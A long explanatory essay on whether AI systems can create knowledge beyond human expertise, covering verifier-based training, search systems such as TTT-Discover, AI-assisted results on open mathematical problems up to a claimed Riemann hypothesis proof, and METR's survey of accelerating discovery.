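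TTT-Discover, from January 2026, goes further by training the model on the problem it is trying to solve. Like RLVR, it runs a loop of attempts, scores and updates. Ordinary training rewards a high average score, so three answers scoring 0.9 each are better than answers scoring 0.5, 0.5 and 0.99. For a discovery, only the best answer matters, so TTT-Discover favours attempts that might set a record and starts new attempts from the most promising earlier ones.

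According to the summary Cunningham quotes, TTT-Discover set new records on almost every problem its developers tried. They reported their results on all of the problems, not only the successes. The problems covered mathematics, biology, algorithm design and low-level code for graphics chips. Some of that code ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier code. Experts or competition organisers reviewed the solutions.

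One of the mathematical problems was Erdős's minimum overlap problem. You split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of n numbers, subtract each number in one group from each number in the other, and count how often each difference occurs. The goal is to find how small the largest count can be, as a fraction of n, when n is very large. TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound from about 0.38092 to about 0.38088. The new bound can be checked, and it narrows the range of possible answers but doesn't solve the problem.

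Problems like this suit search because every valid attempt gets a score that reflects even small improvements. AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover can therefore make progress long before they find anything new. They can't improve gradually on a conjecture that is either proved or not, unless someone can turn it into a problem with a score.

People also choose the problem, decide what a solution should look like and write the scoring program. The design of the search also affects the results. Cunningham notes that Claude Opus 4.6 made a piece of code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard software around the model, and 427 times faster with an experimental version of that software.

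### Sharing knowledge and creating it

Cunningham, an economist, distinguishes between models that share knowledge and models that create it, though he regards the difference as one of degree. Models that share knowledge learn from human judgement, so they can answer questions up to the limits of human expertise but rarely beyond them. Those that create it can extend these limits because they learn from a source of truth, such as a proof checker or a program's measured running time.

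He expects the two kinds to differ in how much they gain from extra computing. Someone who asks a chatbot what an expert would say about a rash gets most of the benefit from one answer, and a thousand more add little. With a knowledge-creating model, using billions of tokens on one problem can be worthwhile if the solution is widely useful. A practical test is whether verified results keep improving with more attempts. If they do, the model is doing more than looking up what people know.

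The RLVR experiments complicate his account of where this ability comes from. Training against a source of truth often made models more reliable without extending the range of problems they could solve, and AlphaEvolve found new algorithms without training its language model on the problems. Whether a system can produce new knowledge seems to depend on all of its parts, including the verifier and the number of attempts, and not just on how developers trained the model.

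David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argued more broadly that human data can't contain discoveries people have yet to make, so AI systems will have to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They also objected to rewards based on an expert's opinion of a plan before anyone tries it, because a system trained this way can't learn a better strategy if the expert fails to recognise it. They would instead base rewards on outcomes such as exam results or a person's heart rate.

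One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This is strong evidence that experience can add a great deal to what a system learns from people in mathematics. It's less convincing for medicine, where outcomes take years and depend on many things besides the treatment, and where a system can't make millions of mistakes on patients. Cunningham thinks the need for new experiments varies between fields. If a subject has a simple underlying structure, more thinking can replace some of the data, but otherwise somebody has to collect it.

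### Whether imitation can teach learning

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that imitation can't produce the open-ended learning that Silver and Sutton want. A model could be trained to imitate a program that learns an Atari game from scratch over a million steps, and then have its weights frozen. Byrnes accepts that this model might copy how the program plays at some stage, but he doubts that it could keep improving as the program did. The program improved by changing its own weights, and the frozen model would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes without changing any of its own. He thinks the only practical way to get the result of a long learning process is to run that process.

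He applies this to a group of human geniuses in a sealed data centre. He thinks they would have invented new sciences after a hundred years. He doesn't expect language models with fixed weights to do the same, however much text they can read at once. Even if they had a textbook on a completely unfamiliar science, he doubts they could understand it well enough to criticise and build on it.

One commenter suggested that a model could work something out from the text in front of it, and developers could then train a model on the result and repeat the process. Byrnes replied that the learning would then come from the program running this loop, not from imitation. Another commenter asked why storing new facts in a database and using them later shouldn't count as learning, since the database could eventually hold the equivalent of a thousand unwritten textbooks. Byrnes distinguishes storing information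 from acquiring new ways of thinking, and he did not accept the database as an example of the second. He said the same of recent methods that convert a document into a change of weights almost immediately.

These answers narrow his claim. RLVR and TTT-Discover both change a model's weights in response to the model's own attempts, so an argument about imitation alone doesn't rule out what they might achieve. But ProRL's early plateau is some reason to doubt that they can keep building on their own results for as long as AlphaGo Zero did.

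Byrnes also sets a high standard for going beyond the training data. When a researcher told him in another discussion that a coding agent had reached conclusions nobody knew, he answered that a conclusion doesn't go beyond the training data in his sense if an outsider can read and immediately understand it. By that standard, a short proof of a famous conjecture might not count, even if mathematicians had failed to find it for decades. His argument is about whether models can build new fields, and a model could solve many open problems without doing that.

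### Where human expertise remains

Outcome training for language models starts from a model that has already learned from human writing, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights. Wu and colleagues think it unlikely that RLVR could produce advanced reasoning in a model as weak as GPT-2. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found that a response is much easier to teach if the starting model already produces it fairly often. It also describes earlier work in which one family of models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. Those rewards contained no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have drawn on something the models had already learned.

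People also choose the training problems. These must be hard enough that the model sometimes fails and easy enough that it sometimes succeeds, unless they have partial rewards like those for the programming puzzles. Choosing problems takes less expertise than writing out solutions, but somebody has to decide which skills are worth practising.

People also write the verifier, and a mistake in it matters more as the number of attempts grows. If a verifier wrongly accepts one incorrect answer in 1,000, a model with no correct solution has a 63 per cent chance of passing at least once in 1,000 attempts. Training would then reward the incorrect answer and make similar ones more common.

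## Open mathematical problems solved by AI, and what the solutions drew on

The ceiling version of the dependence argument holds that models cannot surpass human knowledge. One clear case of a model solving a problem that people had tried and failed to solve would refute it. Mathematics is a good place to look for one, because mathematicians can check a proof they could not have found.

### Forgotten answers to Erdős's questions

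The website erdosproblems.com tracks 1,179 conjectures that Paul Erdős left. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that number 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper with the solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how he and Mark Sellke, who was working for OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more of the problems and partial solutions to another 11. Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had solved number 1089, apparently without the paper's author knowing that Erdős had asked the question.

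By early 2026, AI tools had helped to reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly by searching the literature. Those searches don't count against the argument that models depend on human expertise, since people had already written the answers down. In many other cases, a model combined known theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model wrote an original and valid proof with little human help.

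Those two proofs already refute the ceiling version if it is taken literally. But Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that solving one of these problems usually has no wider implications, and that a solution to an obscure one often goes unnoticed. Some of the problems may have been open only because hardly anyone had tried to solve them. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said at the time that parts of the internet had "vastly overhyped" every individual result.

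### Unit distances

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a much better-known conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns the maximum number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface.

A square grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, with neighbours one unit apart, has nearly 2 million pairs of points at distance one. Placing the same points closer together can produce more of these pairs. If the spacing is 1/5, each point is one unit from the points five steps away along a row or column, and also from those three steps along one axis and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Away from the edges, every point then has 12 partners instead of 4. If the spacing is 1/√325, it has 24, because 325 equals 1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15². The million points then form nearly 12 million pairs.

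The number of partners depends on how numbers factorise. A grid point can stand for a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this system, ordinary primes such as 5 and 13 split into two factors:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the origin, and different choices of factor give different points. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) is 4 + 7i, while (2 + i)(3 − 2i) is 8 − i. Both 4² + 7² and 8² + 1² equal 65. Each additional prime that splits in this way doubles the number of choices.

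The trouble is that each doubling needs a new and larger prime, so the distance gets longer and the grid needs far more points to contain it. The best grids give roughly

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent is always above 1 but sinks towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. Choose any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.001, and for large enough n the count should stay below n raised to that power.

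There was good reason to believe him, since nobody had found a substantially better arrangement than the grid in almost 80 years. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is on the order of n^(4/3), far above what the grid achieves. But the limit could have been that high only because the available proof methods were weak, so it was natural to try to lower it rather than look for a better arrangement.

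The counterexample takes its points from number systems studied in algebraic number theory. These systems extend the whole numbers further than a + bi does, and in them one prime can split into many factors. As the system grows, the same few primes provide more choices, so larger primes aren't needed. The number of points also grows, but in suitable systems the choices and the points both grow at steady rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that each enlargement doubles the number of partners and multiplies the number of points by 1,000. Since 1,000^0.1 is about 2, each of n points then has about n^0.1 partners, and the number of pairs is around n^1.1 however large n gets. Any fixed increase in the exponent above 1, even a much smaller one, refutes the conjecture.

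Number theorists have known since the 1960s that suitable number systems can keep growing for ever. Few people who study arrangements of points would have needed that theory, and number theorists had little reason to apply it to such arrangements. Erdős's grid was the simplest case of the same idea, so the connection was implicit in the literature, much like Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease. It took far more work to develop than that link did, because somebody had to choose the number systems and prove that the points behave as required.

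OpenAI's model produced the construction. Nine outside mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, verified it and wrote up the argument more clearly, according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*. Will Sawin of Princeton then sharpened the result.

Within a week, other mathematicians had adapted its central technique to the sum-product conjecture, as Bazett describes in *A new 'golden age' of mathematics may be dawning*. Adding the numbers from 1 to 10 in pairs gives 19 different sums, and multiplying them gives 42 different products. Doing the same with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 gives 55 different sums and 19 different products. The conjecture said that as a set of numbers gets larger, at least one of these two counts must grow almost as fast as the square of the set's size. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have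 mixed feelings* reports that the adapted technique disproved it.

This reuse is the best evidence that the model found more than an isolated answer. It is fair to call the result a borrowed technique, since all the theory came from people, but human mathematicians make many of their own discoveries this way, and specialists had failed to find this one. The Indian Express columnist, a mathematician, had assumed three years earlier that language models could retrieve information but not think originally about mathematics. He now writes that this assumption "has not aged well".

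### A counterexample that a student could check

Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. The conjecture concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). You can undo it by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y).

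The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. For this example, it is 1 everywhere. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind always undoes the first. A counterexample has to keep the determinant constant and non-zero but send two different points to the same place, so that no map can undo it. Anyone can check both properties with an algebra program.

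Fable worked on the problem on 19 July, and Alpöge then posted a formula on social media. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have verified the formula. The human contribution that day seems to have been small, although Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem. The problem was famous, and Stephen Smale had put it on a list of 18 problems for the next century in 1998.

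The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who called the AI's solution "exactly the kind of thing I would expect AI to be able to do". He said the counterexample itself "tells us essentially nothing", and distinguished between proving a statement and finding a single exception to one. There are a great many polynomials, and machines can search through them more easily than people can.

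Blumberg is right that one exception may explain very little, but a machine couldn't have found this one just by trying every possibility. There are 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, maps with three variables, no terms above the third degree and no coefficients other than −1, 0 and 1. Checking even these at a billion a second would take more than a trillion years. The model must have had some way of narrowing the search. It could have been a deep insight about polynomials or a lucky restriction to formulas of a convenient shape, and we can't tell which from the formula alone.

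His point also applies much less to the unit distance result, although that was a counterexample too. It required an arrangement for each of infinitely many values of n and a proof that they all work, and it gave other mathematicians a technique to use elsewhere.

### A short proof that people had missed

OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture also came in July. The conjecture is about graphs, which are dots connected by lines. In the 1970s several mathematicians guessed that every graph has a set of loops that together include each line exactly twice, unless the graph has a line whose removal would cut part of it off from the rest. For example, the corners and edges of a cube form a graph, and the loops around the cube's six faces include each edge exactly twice because every edge belongs to two faces.

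People had proved this conjecture for many kinds of graph but never in general. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's proof needed surprisingly few new ideas. It combined methods people had already tried and extended them slightly. Noga Alon of Princeton was surprised that the proof was so short for a conjecture that had received so much attention.

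OpenAI released the prompt, so in this case outsiders can see what people contributed on the day. The model's instructions were to divide the work among as many as 64 agents (copies of the model working in parallel), not to dismiss the problem as unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours on it before considering giving up. Sutherland described most of the prompt as scaffolding to make the model put in the effort. By Howlett's account, then, people added persistence and organisation to the published methods.

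Sutherland thinks people missed the proof because experts and students avoid problems with a reputation for being hard, so those problems stay unsolved. He expects models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. This makes the result less impressive as mathematics, but it still weakens the claim that human knowledge is a ceiling for models. If the human record contains every method a proof needs and people have not found the proof in half a century, a model that learned only those methods can go beyond what people know.

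### Navier–Stokes and the people who were already there

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, asks whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed at some point after a finite time. The official wording allows a solution in which a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. In September OpenAI announced such a solution, in which the speed does become infinite. The better-known question, about a fluid with no outside force, is still open.

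Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, gives OpenAI's account of how its system reached the result. OpenAI began with groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages. Nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction, and got a promising result. OpenAI then moved agents over from other Millennium problems and passed useful findings between the groups. Eventually about 10,000 agents were working at once. They produced some 130 billion tokens and reached a solution 88 hours after the start. Writing the solution in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, and checking it took another 17 hours.

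The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had already used Claude and OpenAI's Codex on a related problem, constructing flows with infinite speeds for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They built on several years of published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whom Buckmaster credits with the basic idea. OpenAI says it decided to try the Millennium problems partly because it had heard rumours that someone had solved two of them, and it later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

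Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, so he asked whether OpenAI's new model had learned from them, though he stressed that he did not know. After investigating, OpenAI replied that his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, and that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the unpublished work. Awan concludes there is no basis for accusing the company of copying. That seems fair, but the evidence is the company's own statement, and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

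The dispute shows how hard it is to rule out contamination for an open problem. Researchers can search for published answers to an exam, but the relevant text here would have been private drafts that were weeks old. Even if OpenAI's account is complete, the system did not have to invent the approach, because experts had already started a programme for building forced flows of this sort. Finishing it is still a new result. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution of their own, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

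### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them. Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI has said that manuscripts without one could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The total is therefore weak evidence of how many are correct.

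Two of the most important results concern prime numbers. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula for estimating the number is off by only 38,263. How large such errors can get depends on the zeta function, or more exactly on the inputs for which it equals zero. These inputs are complex numbers, each with a real and an imaginary part. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that apart from some trivial exceptions every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the error for primes up to x is less than

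√x · ln x / 8π

for every x above 2,657. At a trillion that is about 1.1 million. Zeros with larger real parts would allow much larger errors at numbers too big for anyone to check.

L-functions generalise the zeta function and describe, for instance, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. For decades number theorists could not rule out that some L-functions have a zero that is a real number very close to 1, called a Landau–Siegel zero. In one manuscript, OpenAI claimed to have proved that there are none. In another, it claimed to have proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis for L-functions, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which the real parts of all the zeros are at least some fixed distance below 1. This implies the first result.

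Mathematicians soon wrote shorter proofs that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. Ben Green of Oxford got his proof by talking to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and said "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, reduced the argument to three pages, also with AI's help. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who assembled another version, asks a model for the main idea, then tries to fill in the details himself.

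So many independent versions are a strong check on the result. They also show that at least this machine proof was not too long for people to learn from. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal had spent decades trying to prove the same thing, so it is hard to argue that the problem was open because mathematicians had neglected it. He found the proof more emotional than the quasi-Riemann result, "because it's what I really tried to do".

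### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Building on earlier human research, Claude raised the share of zeros known to have a real part of 1/2 from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American reported that it tried 650 ideas that failed, and that its human supervisors did little more than encourage it. In August, James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medallist, did not think Claude was close to proving the full hypothesis and saw "no pathway for any of these approaches" to it. Even a proof for 100 per cent of the zeros would not prove the hypothesis, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros make up 0 per cent.

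He may have been right about those approaches, but the proof that Alpöge announced on 20 November took a different one. Alpöge says he found it with Claude. It covers both the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to a large family of L-functions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his letter about the proof. The letter's timeline starts with one of OpenAI's results of 6 October, so the project was less than six weeks old when Alpöge reached the generalised hypothesis on 16 November.

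The argument is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for an easier version of the problem, about equations in finite number systems. The method shows that an equation has at most a certain number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at every one of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so the equation can have at most 1,000 solutions. A root can be repeated, as 2 is three times in (x − 2)³. If every solution is a root repeated at least ten times, the equation can have at most 100 solutions.

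Repeated roots have no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers, because mathematicians detect them by differentiating a polynomial, and a whole number can't be differentiated that way. Alpöge writes that he decided to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, one of them recent, and found the right place to apply them. Claude then proposed to imitate repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that convert a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. The chain used √X lifts to handle the primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

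He says a person chose the direction and the model supplied many of the decisive steps, sometimes using mathematics he had not mastered. His is the only detailed account, and he works for Anthropic, which went public that week. The account may well be accurate, but the case is less clear-cut than the cycle double cover proof, for which OpenAI published the prompt.

The proof's correctness is far less open to doubt. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, too much for anyone to read through. Lean uses a small program called a kernel to check that each step follows from the axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The day after the announcement, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical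 library certified the proof. Two of the checkers they used come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. It compiled every file, found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second kernel over the 1.5 million declarations behind them. Proof-checking software can't verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so Rubinstein also listed the five theorems and explained why their formal statements are the right ones. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, his colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, which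 passed checks with six different kernels.

Nobody yet fully understands the proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still rests on thirteen statements that it takes from the Lean code or leaves for later. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize, whose rules predate such systems, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, also has a 940-page draft proof, but he says it has many problems and is far from ready.

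These were the contributions and checks in each case as of late November 2026:

| Result | What people contributed | What the model added | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | The number theory, a clearer write-up | The construction | Nine outside mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture | The choice of problem | The formula | Several independent mathematicians |
| Cycle double cover | Partial proofs, a published prompt | A general proof | Alon and others have commented on it as a proof |
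| Navier–Stokes with a force | Earlier work on forced flows | A solution with infinite speed | OpenAI, using Lean |
| No Landau–Siegel zeros | Decades of number theory | The first proof | Mathematicians who re-proved it |
| Riemann hypothesis | The direction of attack | Many of the decisive steps | Several groups, using independent Lean checkers |

### The failures that nobody announces

A list of successes doesn't show how often models succeed. If a company tries its model on 2,000 open problems and the model solves 1 per cent of them, the company can announce 20 solutions and has no reason to mention the other 1,980 problems. Howlett describes AI companies searching the literature for open problems that their models can solve, and OpenAI turned to Navier–Stokes after also putting its agents to work on the other Millennium problems. The announcements therefore favour problems that suit the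 models, and can lead readers to assume that the next famous problem will be solved just as easily.

A fair estimate of how often AI solves open problems requires choosing the problems and the amount of effort before the attempts begin. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, does this by giving each model the same budget on each of 68 open problems. The full list of 1,179 Erdős conjectures is a poor substitute because it includes many that people had already solved, and the rest have not received equal effort.

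An earlier test, First Proof, showed how many wrong proofs models produce, which the announcements leave out. In early 2026 eleven mathematicians posed ten problems whose proofs they had finished but not published, and gave the public a week to solve them with AI. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the eleven, said that a model will offer a confident solution 90 per cent of the time. Litt looked at many of the entries and found most of them bogus, though a few seemed possibly correct. One problem was contaminated because Martin Hairer, who set it, had forgotten that a partial proof was on his own website. Models have improved greatly since then, but without a proof checker, a person still has to sort the correct proofs from the wrong ones.

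The Millennium problems are a small set, not chosen by any AI company, against which AI's successes can be counted. The Clay Institute published the list in 2000, and six of the seven were open at the start of 2026. AI systems have since helped to solve one and have produced a solution to the forced version of another. Understanding AI notes that superforecasters had given only a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann hypothesis answers the charge of cherry-picking, because for decades people had named it in advance as the test. He is right that Anthropic can't be accused of searching for a forgotten problem that happened to be easy, but one success doesn't show how often AI systems can solve problems this hard.

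Mathematicians' own experience is less subject to this bias, because they pick problems for their own reasons. Gowers described two occasions when GPT-5.6 Pro solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. He found it "very strange and not particularly pleasant", according to The Decoder. But people are more likely to talk about such successes than about the times a model gave them useless answers.

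### New results and new concepts

The unit distance result and the cycle double cover proof refute the claim that language models can't solve problems no one has solved. People had worked on each problem for decades, and the models produced the decisive constructions. Selective reporting doesn't change this, because one success is enough to refute the claim. How well exam scores predict performance on open problems remains untested, because nobody has yet published the failed attempts needed to test it.

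Solving an open problem does not by itself show that the solution contains a new concept. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that resolving the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. As recently as October, he still guessed that people and AI together might make progress on it around 2050.

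Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which came from searching further than a person could. To measure the range of this search, he sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined two different fields. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software sorted the steps by the names of files and results. A sample of five is also too small to distinguish proofs by AI from proofs by people. Still, the figures fit the second of Tao's two possibilities better than the first.

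The comparison with Deep Blue goes too far, because Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second under rules that a program could enumerate, whereas the model had some basis for choosing a chain √X links long. Alpöge found this idea startling. Maynard was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

Zero became a concept in its own right once people could use it to ask questions they couldn't express before. It's too early to tell whether chained theta lifts will do the same, because mathematicians are still trying to restate the proof in terms they can follow. Alpöge himself expects others to simplify the proof massively, and they may find that the chain was only a roundabout version of something familiar.

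## Which unsolved problems AI can make progress on

Most of the successes in mathematics became known because a company announced them. For its August 2026 survey, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR instead gathered counts and records going back several years and looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when it thought the effects of AI might become visible. For example, a field might solve about two problems a year for a decade and then six in one year. This method also picks up discoveries by people who used AI without saying so, but it can't show that AI caused the change.

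METR used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and warns that mistakes probably remain despite its own checks. METR could count only public discoveries.

### Where discovery has sped up

The sharpest rise was in reports of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. This table compares METR's counts for 2025 with those for part of 2026. The yearly rate assumes that reports keep arriving at the same pace:

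| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | 2026 reports credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a file-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18, and possibly 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

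Reports that credit AI account for only part of the rise. In less than six months, cURL had 21 reports that didn't mention AI, more than twice its total for 2025. Some of the finders may have used AI without saying so, or more people may have been looking.

The counts also give minor and serious flaws equal weight. Twelve of the 15 cURL reports credited to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company VulnCheck recorded 45 per cent more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more that attackers were known to have exploited. Exploitation can come months or years after a report, so that gap may narrow.

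METR thinks mathematical discovery has probably sped up, but finds the change much harder to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers on the main preprint server in July 2026, compared with 377 in January and an average of 368 a month in 2025. However, a paper isn't necessarily a discovery, and AI makes papers easier to write.

Lists of problems that mathematicians drew up in advance are better evidence, but few of the problems have been solved. Ben Green of Oxford keeps a list of 100, and people solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025. By August 2026 two more had been solved and a third was half solved, with AI contributing to one of the two solutions and to the half solution. Even if the half solution is counted as a whole one, the chance of three or more solutions in a period that long would be about 11 per cent if they still arrived at random at the old rate. METR calls its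 evidence from such lists weak. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, has 17 solutions. Most of the solutions date from 2010 or earlier, and none is credited to AI.

Solutions to Erdős problems also seem to have sped up, but METR had to date each solution by the year of the paper cited for it. The rate had already risen in 2024, for reasons METR can't explain. Its survey mentions Claude's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't count it as a solution. The full proof and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came after the survey, so a new count would probably show a clearer rise.

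### The missing rise in optimisation

Optimisation means doing the same job with less time or fewer resources. METR followed seven long-running series of optimisation progress and found no clear acceleration in any. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers have credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6 per cent faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems such as delivery routes, became 0.6 to 13.1 per cent faster with each annual release from 2022 to 2025.

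AI has contributed to two of the series. One is a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, and five AI contributions account for a small share of that. In the other, competitors race to train a program to recognise images, and an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent. Earlier human improvements were often of similar size.

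METR finds this puzzling because TTT-Discover had set records on several optimisation problems in January with a simple model and very little computing, and because AI companies have often announced that their own AI tools made their systems more efficient. It offers four possible explanations:

1. People may have spent much more on looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $100 million of model use for finding and fixing them.
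2. Models may be worse at optimisation than at finding vulnerabilities, compared with people.
3. Companies may be keeping their improvements secret.
4. The records may be too poor to show a rise. Gurobi publishes one figure a year, and the 2026 figure was not out.

Developers have a good commercial reason to keep discoveries secret. Cunningham argues that new knowledge is worth most to someone who has it exclusively, so developers will prefer to use it themselves or license it to partners. Secrecy could hide much of the progress in training AI models, but it doesn't explain the lack of visible progress on Stockfish, whose code is public and which anyone can try to improve.

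Even a large improvement to one part of a system may have little effect on the whole. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one routine 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1 per cent. Those figures imply that the routine took up only about 5 per cent of the training time.

Another possible reason, which METR doesn't list, is that the series follow programs that skilled people have been improving for years. Each new record has to beat all the earlier ones, whereas a vulnerability adds to the count even if it is easier to find than the last. AI may be much better at speeding up code that nobody has worked hard to optimise. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) claims that Claude made more than 30 open models used in biology about four times faster on average, in under four weeks. The models' developers presumably cared more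 about accuracy than speed. If AI is mostly speeding up neglected programs, METR's series would not show it.

### Four conditions

The cost of solving a problem by repeated attempts can be put in a simple formula. Suppose each attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and a share p of attempts succeed. The average cost of a verified solution is

(a + c) / p

If each attempt costs $1 and one in 10,000 succeeds, a solution costs $10,000 on average when checking is free, and about $50 million when checking each attempt takes a $5,000 laboratory test.

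The verifier has to be reliable, because when only a small share of the model's answers are correct, even rare mistakes can let through more wrong answers than right ones. That share will be higher if people have already recorded the methods and facts the solution needs. If the solution depends on a measurement nobody has made, the model can only guess, and checking its guess may require the same measurement.

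So a problem should be most likely to give way when:

1. there is a reliable and cheap verifier;
2. somebody can afford many attempts;
3. the ingredients of the solution are already in the record;
4. the solution doesn't need data that nobody has collected.

METR's series are a poor test of the first condition because nearly all of them meet it to some extent. As METR points out, most of science can't be reduced to a single number, and the problems that can be are generally easy to check.

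Optimisation shows that the four conditions are not enough. The competition to train a small language model seems to meet all of them, yet AI has added little. The conditions don't account for how much improvement is left to find or how good the human competitors are. Similarly, the Hutter Prize rewards the smallest compressed copy of a fixed extract from Wikipedia. Entries are easy to check, but nobody has improved on the record since October 2023, though perhaps few people have tried to win the prize with a language model.

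Stockfish meets the first condition less well than it appears to. The result of each game is certain, but it can take a great many games to tell whether a change to the program helped. A gain of one rating point raises the program's expected score against its old version from 50 to about 50.14 per cent. If half the games are draws, a gain that small takes about 240,000 games to reach twice the standard error.

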